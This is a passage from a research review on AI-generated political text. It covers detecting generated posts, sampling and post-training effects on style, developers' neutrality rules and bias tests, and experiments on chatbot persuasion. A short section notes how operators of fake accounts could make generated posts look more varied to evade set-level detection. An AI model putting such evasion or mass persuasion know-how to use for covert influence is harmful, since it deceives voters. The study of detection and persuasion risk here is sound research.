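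Gunjan and colleagues expected larger gaps between generated and real posts for fast-moving, decentralized events than for institutional ones such as elections. They conclude that the results broadly fit this expectation, but their figures make that doubtful. The two largest gaps in sentiment are for the presidential elections, and the largest gap in length is for the midterms, which they had classed as comparatively routine.

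The mixture of sources makes comparisons between crises even harder. The real posts about the Iran war, nearly half of the real collection, are YouTube comments. Those about other crises combine short tweets with long Reddit posts, while the generated posts came from one chatbot. The researchers also couldn't verify who wrote the real posts, so bots may have written some of them. Bots that repeat a slogan would make the public look more uniform than it is, hiding part of the difference between real and generated posts, while bots that paste in long articles would exaggerate that difference.

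### Replies and simulated users

Other researchers have found generated posts to be calmer than real ones, and the task given to the models probably explains much of the disagreement. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, gave four models about 23,000 posts on climate change from Twitter and Reddit. In one task, the models received a post without instructions and replied to it. In the other, the researchers told them to continue the post as if they were its author. A classifier then scored each text for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, surprise and neutrality.

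Most generated texts expressed weaker emotion than the originals, and anger and fear were generally weaker in replies than in continuations. When Google's Gemma model replied to emotional Reddit comments, more than half of its replies were neutral, whichever emotion the comment expressed. When it continued the comments as their author, 34 percent of its continuations of angry comments were also angry. Xu and colleagues also report that angry texts became more common overall, which seems to conflict with the lower anger scores. Both can be true if the classifier labels a text by its highest-scoring emotion, even when that score is modest.

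A chatbot that receives an angry post without instructions will probably answer as a helpful assistant instead of joining the argument. Its replies are therefore weak evidence of how a model writes when someone asks it to pose as a member of the public. The audit came closer to asking ChatGPT to join the argument.

The amount of information a model is given about the person it imitates also affects what it writes. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US election. Each model replied to the same posts as the person it was imitating. In one version, it received only a number for that person's political leaning, and in the other, the person's biography and 30 of their tweets.

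When the prompt gave only the user's political leaning, the models wrote few toxic replies. When it included the user's tweets, they wrote more, and Google's models exceeded the real users' rate of about 5 percent. These rates aren't comparable with the audit's averages, because Nudo and colleagues scored toxicity with a different program and counted the replies that scored above 0.6 instead of averaging the scores. Within their study, most models' replies tended to be more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt, so the models did more than copy the user's usual tone.

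Adding users' tweets to the prompt also changed the political leaning of the models' replies. When DeepSeek imitated Republican users, about 45 percent of its replies were pro-Republican if it was given only their leaning, and 95 percent if it was also given their tweets. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent. DeepSeek also used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. Nudo and colleagues call this "generative exaggeration", meaning that a model amplifies a person's most conspicuous traits. The example tweets all came from the election debate, which may have encouraged the partisanship. Still, a model's replies may seem neutral only because the prompt had too little information about which side to take.

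The subject also affects the tone of generated posts. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) compares Reddit posts by people with disabilities with posts about disability written by three models. About 53 percent of the real posts were negative overall, while the generated ones were mostly positive and used words like "grateful" and "proud". Alsadhan found a similar cheerfulness in GPT-4o's imitations of Obama and Trump, and describes a "congeniality filter" that keeps models from being sharp or critical. If ChatGPT has such a filter, it did not prevent the hostile election posts in the audit.

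*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) used the same sentiment and toxicity programs as the audit. The researchers had nine open models reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of real users, then trained classifiers to tell the models' replies from real ones. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly all the models, and differences in emotional tone persisted even after the researchers tried to make the replies more human. But a feature's importance to a classifier shows only that the two groups differ, not whether the models were too polite or too rude.

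The other clues varied by model. On X, the number of hashtags helped identify replies by Llama and Mistral models in particular, while Qwen did not match people's use of emojis well. Most of these models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so these clues may not apply to the much larger models behind current chatbots.

### Detecting a set of posts

A single generated post is difficult to distinguish from a real one. In Pagan and colleagues' work, a classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time when the models had only a description of the user they were imitating. Its accuracy fell to 70–80 percent when the researchers also gave the models examples of the user's writing and related posts, and chose the most human-looking of 20 attempts. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) reports that human readers were right 54 percent of the time about posts from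 a model adapted to social media, barely better than guessing.

Even a classifier with 75 percent accuracy is of little use if generated posts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are generated, and the classifier correctly labels 75 percent of each kind. It flags 75 generated posts and 2,475 real ones, so only about 3 percent of the flagged posts are generated.

A stricter detection method avoids most of these false alarms but excludes most posts. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) searched Reddit for generated comments and counted only those its detector scored at 0.99 or higher. It also excluded comments under 250 tokens, because short texts are harder to classify, which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million comments. In the politics forum, the share it identified as generated peaked at 1.28 percent in September 2023. The audit's generated posts averaged 23 words,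 so this method would have excluded nearly all of them.

A set of posts provides more evidence than a single post. If the 75 percent classifier examines 50 posts that are either all generated or all real, it should flag about 37 if they are generated and about 13 if they are real, so the two would rarely be confused. A set can also be suspicious when its individual posts are not, for example if 500 posts all have between 18 and 24 words.

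Nudo and colleagues found that the models' replies used a richer vocabulary than people's replies in small samples but a more repetitive one in large samples. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), which compared generated and real comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos. As the sets of comments grew, the generated ones lost variety faster than the human ones. The human comments dated from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were widely available, which removes one of the audit's uncertainties.

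Someone running fake accounts could hide part of this uniformity. In the study by Tripto and colleagues, changing a single model's randomness settings made almost no difference, but the generated comments became more varied when the researchers combined about 15 models per video and gave each one a particular topic or attitude. The human comments were still more varied, though by a smaller margin. An operator could also mix in human-written text, like the copied articles on the Russian website that OpenAI investigated.

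Gunjan and colleagues propose their audit as a complement to detectors that judge single texts, but they didn't build or test a detector. They compared one chatbot with a broad public. An investigator would have to compare a suspicious group of accounts with a genuine group that cares about the same subject. The genuine group may also be very uniform, because its members share vocabulary, sources and opinions. Their posts aren't independent evidence, so a classifier that mistakes one member's post for generated text may make the same mistake about most of the others.

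*Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) provides an example of this problem. It measures how similar in meaning the messages within individual Telegram channels and Reddit forums are, on a scale where 1 means identical and varied discussion typically scores 0.2 to 0.3. In discussions of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the Telegram channels scored between 0.32 and 0.46. The Reddit forum r/CredibleDefense scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the forum's higher scores to its small community, narrow subject and specialist military vocabulary, and see no sign of coordination.

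Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore combined similarity with three other signals: a limited vocabulary, bursts of posting, and phrases shared with other channels. Rybar, a pro-Russian channel, had the most similar messages of the six Telegram channels but came last among them in the combined ranking, mainly because its posts are in Russian. It shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels, and Russian word endings made its vocabulary look more varied. The ranking also couldn't show whether a model had written any of the posts. Nobody had established which posts were generated or coordinated, so the researchers could not calculate error rates.

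A convincing test would hide known sets of generated posts among real ones and include genuine groups that are easy to mistake for fake ones, such as specialist forums or campaigns that give supporters a template to post. It would measure how many posts the detector needs and how often it flags a genuine group. It would also need to show that the detector can identify which accounts belong together, since covert accounts aren't labeled as a set. Even a low error rate could do harm on a large platform. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine groups, it would flag 100 out of every 10,000, and close-knit communities like r/CredibleDefense would be most at risk.

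## Why language models write this way

Comparing finished texts cannot show why GPT-3.5 used "unwavering" where Reagan used "Soviet". The cause could be the settings that control how each word is picked, the prompt, the text the model learned from, the later training that made it an assistant, or the developer's rules on politics. The best tests change one of these and keep the rest fixed. Researchers have tested several of them this way, but mostly on news, fiction, essays and reviews rather than political speech.

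### Picking the likeliest words

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate step called sampling picks one. Two settings control this choice. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favors the tokens that were already more likely.

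Suppose a model has written "We will rebuild the bridges of" and can continue in six ways. The probabilities are invented, and each phrase counts as one token for simplicity.

| Continuation | Model's own probability | Top-p 0.4 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| our nation | 34% | 61% | 53% | 100% |
| this country | 22% | 39% | 22% | 0% |
| America | 16% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
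| our cities | 12% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Ohio | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Pittsburgh | 7% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

With top-p at 0.4, the model can choose only between "our nation" and "this country", because "our nation" alone doesn't reach the threshold. Savoy combined a top-p of 0.4 with a temperature of 0.5. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, "our nation" reaches the threshold alone and the model writes it every time. Without either setting, the model would have named Ohio or Pittsburgh in 16 percent of speeches.

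A low top-p can remove names even when the model is more likely than not to use one. Suppose "our nation" has a probability of 40 percent and 30 different towns have 2 percent each. The model would name a town 60 percent of the time without a cutoff, but never with top-p at 0.4. There are a few stock ways to be vague in a speech and many ways to be specific, so the specific options split their probability and each one is unlikely.

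*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares generated continuations of texts with human ones on six dimensions of style. The text-completion version of GPT-3.5 did very well at a temperature of 1. The same model came second to last when only the temperature was changed, to 0, where a model always takes the most likely token.

Savoy's sampling settings probably reduced the number of names in the speeches and made their phrasing more repetitive. But they are a poor explanation of the cheerful tone, because GPT-4o wrote in the same tone when Alsadhan did not adjust the word probabilities.

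### Short prompts

The prompt changes the probabilities before any sampling. If it mentions a bridge that collapsed in Pittsburgh in January, "Pittsburgh" may become the most likely continuation, and then even a strict top-p setting will keep it. Savoy's first prompt supplied an old speech and a year, but no recent events. To write the 1985 State of the Union from such a prompt, a model must supply the events of 1984 itself, whereas it can use a general phrase like "our shared values" in a speech for any year.

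*“It is important to consult” a linguist*, a study of medical and financial advice from ChatGPT, points out that much of the research on generated language relies on very short prompts, while serious users now favor long, detailed ones. Some of the vagueness that studies find in generated text may therefore be a reasonable response to vague prompts.

Giving the model more material only sometimes makes its writing less neutral. Nudo and colleagues got more toxic and partisan replies when they gave the model a user's own tweets. But in Savoy's follow-up study, GPT-4o never wrote "she" even when the prompt included the full text of the real address.

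Language models also change the style of text they revise, which a shortage of information can't explain because the human draft already supplies the content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had three models revise argumentative essays. Their versions contained 57 to 90 percent more adjectives than the human drafts and 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns. Human revisers typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 percent. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models increased adjectives by at least 40 percent and reduced pronouns by at least 31 percent.

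The loss of pronouns is consistent with Savoy's finding that GPT-3.5 overused "we". GPT-3.5 used "I", "you", "he", "she" and "they" less than any of the six presidents did. Even with the extra uses of "we", pronouns made up 7.4 percent of its tokens, near the bottom of the presidents' range of 7.3 to 9.0 percent.

Models also drop details a writer has supplied. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that they often remove references, along with the dates, when asked to improve a scientific text. Citations are a special kind of detail, so this is only weak evidence that models do the same to speeches. Still, an aide who asks a chatbot to polish a detailed draft should check that the details are still there.

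### Before and after post-training

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and to answer in ways people prefer. If the neutral register came from the text used in the first stage, the base model should already write that way.

Meta released its Llama 3 models in both base and instruction-tuned forms, which allowed a direct comparison. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Reinhart and colleagues took passages of about 500 words from thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, blogs and podcasts. They had six models continue each passage, then compared the results with the original continuation on 66 grammatical and stylistic features.

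The base models used the features at close to human rates, but the post-trained Llama models and GPT-4o did not. They used present participial clauses, as in "we move forward, *building a future for all*", at two to five times the human rate, and 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction". GPT-4o used "tapestry" more than 100 times as often as people did, and certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

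The researchers told the post-trained models to keep the style, tone and diction of the passage, while the base models received only the passage. This small difference in prompting should have helped the post-trained models. Milička and colleagues found something similar with GPT-3.5. The base version followed the style of the source texts better, and the tuned version gave some quite different texts almost the same scores on two of the six dimensions.

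The link between post-training and the style of AI political speech is plausible but indirect, because nobody in these studies had a base model write a State of the Union address. Nouns made up 23.5 percent of the tokens in Savoy's GPT-3.5 speeches, compared with 17.8 to 20.5 percent for the six presidents, and adjectives made up 9.7 percent, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 percent. The speeches are noun-heavy in much the same way as the prose that Reinhart and colleagues trace to post-training.

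Training text also matters because it supplies the stock phrases. Koniaris and colleagues made small models sound more parliamentary by training them on real debates. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that models match human style better in English than in Czech, probably because they were trained on far more English. Newer models are also trained on text that older models generated. Milička and colleagues point out that the oldest base model they tested, which did very well, was also the last one trained without such text. If generated prose keeps entering the training data, future base models may pick up the register before any post-training.

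*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer, instruction-tuned models had less varied grammar and vocabulary than both people and earlier base models, while human news writing stayed stable over time. But the two groups of models differed in age and training text as well as post-training, so any of these could explain the newer models' reduced variety.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

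Preference training can make a model much more uniform than the people who judged its answers. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer the calm version of the legislator's minimum wage speech and 40 percent prefer the angry one. The calm version then scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The developer trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the model's original odds of producing the calm version over the angry one by e^(0.41/β).

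Suppose also that the original model was equally likely to write either version. With β at 1, the trained model writes the calm version 60 percent of the time, which matches the judges' preferences. With β at 0.1, the odds of the calm version are about 58 times what they were in the original model, so the trained model writes it 98 percent of the time. Almost no user will then see the angry version without asking for it, even though 40 percent of the judges preferred it.

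This arithmetic shows that the register could arise this way, but not that it did. None of these studies had judges choose between calm and angry speeches, and the comparison of Llama 3 models cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training. Grammar also doesn't reliably indicate tone. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found more anger-related words in generated scientific text than in human text, but not when models paraphrased human originals. There is strong evidence that post-training makes prose formal and abstract, but only mostly circumstantial evidence that it makes political prose mild.

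### One style or several

If all developers train their models on similar text and preferences, the models might end up with a single style. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analyzed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make people's writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning, according to a summary in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A voter who reads many letters to the editor may notice the similar style even if each letter makes its own point.

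The models do not all sound the same, however. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* concludes that there is no single "AI language", because each model departs from human style in its own way. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models imitate individual reviewers. On a map of writing styles, each model's reviews formed a separate cluster. Reviews by Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2 and both versions of GPT 5.2 (standard and Pro) were further from the human reviews than those by the other two models, and the study describes these four models as less varied. The map was made with t-SNE, which preserves which texts are neighbors better than it preserves long distances, so the separate clusters are more trustworthy than the gaps between them.

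Savoy's generated speeches clustered by model too. Newer models have not grown out of having a house style, at least in reviews.

### What developers ask for

Some political caution is deliberate. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first version, listed "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the default behaviors. Later versions, including the *Model Spec* (2025), contain a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions from different sources.

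OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Users and outside developers cannot override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm. Objectivity is a default that they can override, but only with an explicit instruction. Tone and style are defaults that can shift without one if the context suggests it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a rally speech in favor of a $15 minimum wage has explicitly chosen a side, and the word "rally" may be enough to make the language more heated.

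Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method it calls character training, which rewards answers that fit a list of written traits. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives some of the traits Anthropic has used since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another begins, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". On Claude.ai, the model also receives a system prompt before every conversation, which tells it to avoid unsolicited opinions and to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to keep these standards.

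The US government has since made political neutrality a condition for selling models to it. President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed in July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents, such as the model's acceptable use policy, and for a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

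Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's publication of its bias tests that November with the administration's campaign against "woke AI". That campaign may well have affected what companies chose to publish, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are older than the administration's order. The order also came too late to explain the speeches in Savoy's first two studies. OpenAI's Model Spec came after GPT-3.5 too, although OpenAI may have given similar guidance to the people who rated that model's answers.

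No developer has published an experiment that trains the same model with and without the rules, which would settle how much they matter. Anthropic reports that system prompts can substantially affect even-handedness, so a researcher who uses a model without the developer's system prompt may get different political text than someone who types the same request into the company's chatbot.

### How developers measure neutrality

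OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on the US border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version includes the complaint that the country "is being invaded".

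A model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when the user had not asked for that
- refusing to answer without a valid reason

The result is a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than these older models. OpenAI's own reference answers also scored above zero. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

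OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code, so the figure understates how often bias appears in political responses. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mentions the same evaluation as part of the company's current work but gives no newer scores.

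Anthropic tested language models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, such as requests for essays supporting each party's health care policy. The pairs included requests for arguments, persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97 percent), followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66).

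The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. The test conditions also varied, since the Claude models had their system prompt, which includes instructions on neutrality, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 and 96 percent. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to measure further improvement.

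Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic rewards a model for avoiding politics. OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, and Anthropic reports refusals separately, with rates from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4. Anthropic also measures even-handedness separately from whether answers acknowledge the other side, so a model could get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing two fiercely partisan essays, one for each side, if they were equally good. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side most often, but in only 46 percent of its responses.

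These tests therefore measure something different from what Savoy observed. A speech with no clear position would satisfy neither company if the user had asked for a position. Both companies tested mainly on American politics. Anthropic also tested only single exchanges, so its scores don't show how a model behaves late in a long argument.

### Defaults and limits

If ChatGPT answers the question "Should the minimum wage rise?" with arguments from both sides, that is its default, or what it does when nobody asks for anything else. The answer doesn't show whether ChatGPT would refuse to write a legislator's speech for one side if asked, which would be a limit.

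Persuasion experiments are a good check because the researchers have to assign the model a side. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI argue about a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In their first experiment, with 12,988 participants, the models accepted the assigned side in every conversation. In the second, with 6,157 participants, they did so in all but one, where Claude discussed both sides instead.

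The models argued both for and against the two policies, so they did not generally refuse either side. Claude complied with nearly every request, even though Anthropic had trained Claude models on the trait about not generating rhetoric that could unduly alter political views. Anthropic revises its traits, and "unduly" is open to interpretation, but the trait did not stop Claude from writing one-sided arguments on these two issues.

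A partisan role can also change which messages a model endorses. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine. Human annotators had marked half of the tweets as using a persuasion technique (slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear). The models rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse each tweet in the role of a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user.

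| Role in the prompt | Tweets without a technique | Tweets with a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

When playing typical users, the models responded coolly to loaded tweets, which resembles the measured tone of much generated text. When they played partisans, the gap between left and right was only 0.08 points for plain tweets but 1.02 points for loaded ones. On 3,532 passages from news articles, the gap grew less, from 0.24 points for plain passages to 0.52 for loaded ones.

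Antelmi and colleagues measured how models rate tweets, and a model that rates name-calling favorably might not produce it. The plain and loaded tweets also differed in content. If the loaded ones expressed views that the models associate with the right, the gap in ratings would reflect content as much as technique. A better test would compare calm and angry versions of the same claim. Even so, a single phrase about political leaning changed the ratings, so the "typical user's" low ratings of loaded tweets were a default.

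The political limits on models mostly concern deception and manipulation rather than opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version. One forbids the model to help with the targeted manipulation of political views. Under a separate user-level rule, it should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. In Anthropic's simulated conversations with people running influence operations, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 94 percent. The companies' usage policies also restrict campaigning, and these apply to customers as well as to what a model writes.

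### Slant in even-handed wording

A model can follow every rule about neutral language and still favor a side. A summary of a minimum wage bill could be calm and accurate in every sentence, yet give one side the stronger figures. It could also treat the raise as a question about poverty and never mention small shops, or focus on small shops and never mention poverty.

OpenAI accepts this point and notes that selective evidence or one-sided framing can create bias even when every fact is correct. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models.

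Paired prompts are the best available reply to this objection. An evaluator can ask for the strongest case for a $15 minimum wage and the strongest case against it, then compare the number of arguments, the quality of the evidence and the qualifications in each. If one essay cites employment studies and the other offers slogans, the evaluator can see the difference even if both are polite.

But comparing a pair of essays only reveals differences between them. If both essays discuss only how the minimum wage affects jobs, a reader who sees it as a matter of dignity will find neither satisfactory, and the pair will still score well. Equal treatment can also mislead when the evidence favors one side. On a factual question with a clear answer, two equally confident essays on opposite sides would misinform half of their readers, which is why Anthropic also asks for accuracy.

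The graders are another weak point. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar test, but models that learned from similar text may also share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair as even-handed when one of the answers sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

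People who hold the views in question could catch more of these cases. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side in terms that side would recognize and support. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage could judge whether the essays for their side do this, but the scores Anthropic published came from models.

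## Experiments on whether measured messages change minds

Anthropic and OpenAI publish even-handedness scores produced by models that grade text, but only an experiment with readers can show whether a text changes opinions. Researchers have run such experiments since late 2022, at first mostly with single messages and later with whole conversations.

### Calm messages from early models

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments conducted with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a short message, and rated the policy again. In the first two experiments, some participants read a message that GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 had written in favor of the policy, and others read one by a lay person. The third used only messages by a model. In all three, a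 comparison group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

| Policy | Effect of a model's message | Effect of a lay person's message |
|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 points | 3.36 points |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 points | 2.35 points |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave or voter registration | 3.15 points | not tested |

The models' messages were about as persuasive as the lay people's. The confidence intervals rule out a difference of much more than two points either way, but a two-point difference would be as large as some of the messages' effects.

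About 94 percent of the people who read a model's message about assault weapons thought a human had written it. Readers still rated the writer of a model's message 7.25 points less angry, 3.47 points more logical and 9.44 points less inclined to tell stories than a lay author.

Counting emotional words would have missed the difference in anger. On a 100-point scale of emotional tone, the models' messages averaged 17 and the lay people's 14, not a significant difference. Both are far below the 98 that GPT-4o's presidential speeches scored in Savoy's study. A message about smoking or assault weapons probably needs some grim words, but a writer can use them without attacking anyone. The models' messages resembled the speeches in other respects, with more "we" and more long words than the lay people's messages, and almost no "I".

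Bai and colleagues also tried to estimate how much the calm tone contributed to persuasion. Their mediation analysis multiplies how much less angry the writers of the models' messages seemed than the lay writers by how much readers' support rose for each point of lower perceived anger. The result is 0.28 points, or only about 0.04 points of extra support for each of the roughly 7 points of difference in anger. The writers of the models' messages also seemed less unique than the lay writers, which the analysis associates with a loss of 0.60 points.

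These figures are weak evidence that calmness persuades. Researchers did not assign readers to see an author as calm, and readers who already like an argument may judge its author more kindly. The messages also differed in length, storytelling and vocabulary, so one feature's benefit could have offset another's drawback. The experiments do show that a message can seem calmer than ordinary people's writing and still shift opinion as much.

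Strong Democrats moved more than strong Republicans, and the estimated gap was 5.2 points for the models' messages. The average effects were smaller than that gap, so the messages probably did little to change the minds of the most committed Republicans.

### Messages written for no one in particular

A campaign could try to improve a message by fitting it to each reader. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this with GPT-4 in May 2024. One experiment, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about teachers' political views in the classroom. The model argued against each participant's own position in one of four ways:

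- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's answers at the start of the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the model asked questions and helped participants find their own reasons to change their minds

The treatments mostly moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percent of the scale, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The researchers had expected the interview to do best and the generic message to do worst, but the interview often had the weakest effect, and it had no significant effect on attitudes toward immigration.

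The experiments were large enough to detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so tailoring could still have a smaller benefit. A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that it does. The study had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that most scholars nevertheless accept that tailored messages are effective.

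Anyone producing political text in bulk loses little persuasiveness by not tailoring it to the reader. But Argyle and colleagues' messages were generic only in that the model had not adapted them to the reader. They made strong arguments, and such arguments can still be full of names and figures. For example, "A full-time cashier in Millbrook would earn about $6,200 more a year" is specific even though it is the same for every reader. The experiment therefore doesn't show that vague messages work as well as detailed ones.

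The two studies had different results on whether conversation persuades people more than reading a message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas participants in Argyle and colleagues' study spent a few minutes at most, which may have been too little time for GPT-4 to add much.

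Single messages can also be more persuasive than those in the early studies. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, one AI-generated message moved participants' views of a policy by 9.74 points on average. That figure appears to be the change from before to after reading, without a comparison group, so it may overstate the effect.

### Chatbots and campaign videos

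Campaigns can already persuade voters at scale by showing them videos. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared videos with chatbots in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first experiment, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case from personal experience. Support for such policies rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale after the chat and 0.35 after the video. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot also had no advantage in a second experiment, which compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

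*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a similar result. The studies included the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the comparison with campaign videos, and one study of AI-written propaganda. The average difference between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, that is an advantage of 0.6 points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 2.8.

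There were real differences between the results of the studies behind the average, and the meta-analysis could not reliably explain them. A statistical model that included the type of language model, the format and the subject accounted for 82 percent of the variation, but it fitted six coefficients to only 12 results. It also implied that GPT-3 models persuade better than GPT-4 models when the other factors are equal, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may overfit the data.

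The pooled studies all predate the summer of 2025. That August, three of the researchers who had compared Claude with campaign videos tested newer models in two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. This was the benchmarking study in which chatbots almost never refused to argue a side. On immigration, Chen and colleagues found that the chatbots raised the share of participants who supported in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

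These percentages are not comparable with points on an attitude scale, because a participant who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counts toward the share, while one who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" doesn't. On the original five-point scale, the effects were 0.57 points for the chatbots and 0.42 for the video, or about 14 and 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbots' effect was 50 percent larger than the video's when measured by the share and 37 percent larger when measured on the scale.

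The comparison is also between a long conversation and a short video. The video lasted 43 seconds, enough for perhaps 110 spoken words. The chats could last up to 500 seconds, and the chatbots typically wrote 614 words. A campaign choosing between the two may only need to know that the chat works better, but the result can't show that the chatbots' arguments or style were better than the video's.

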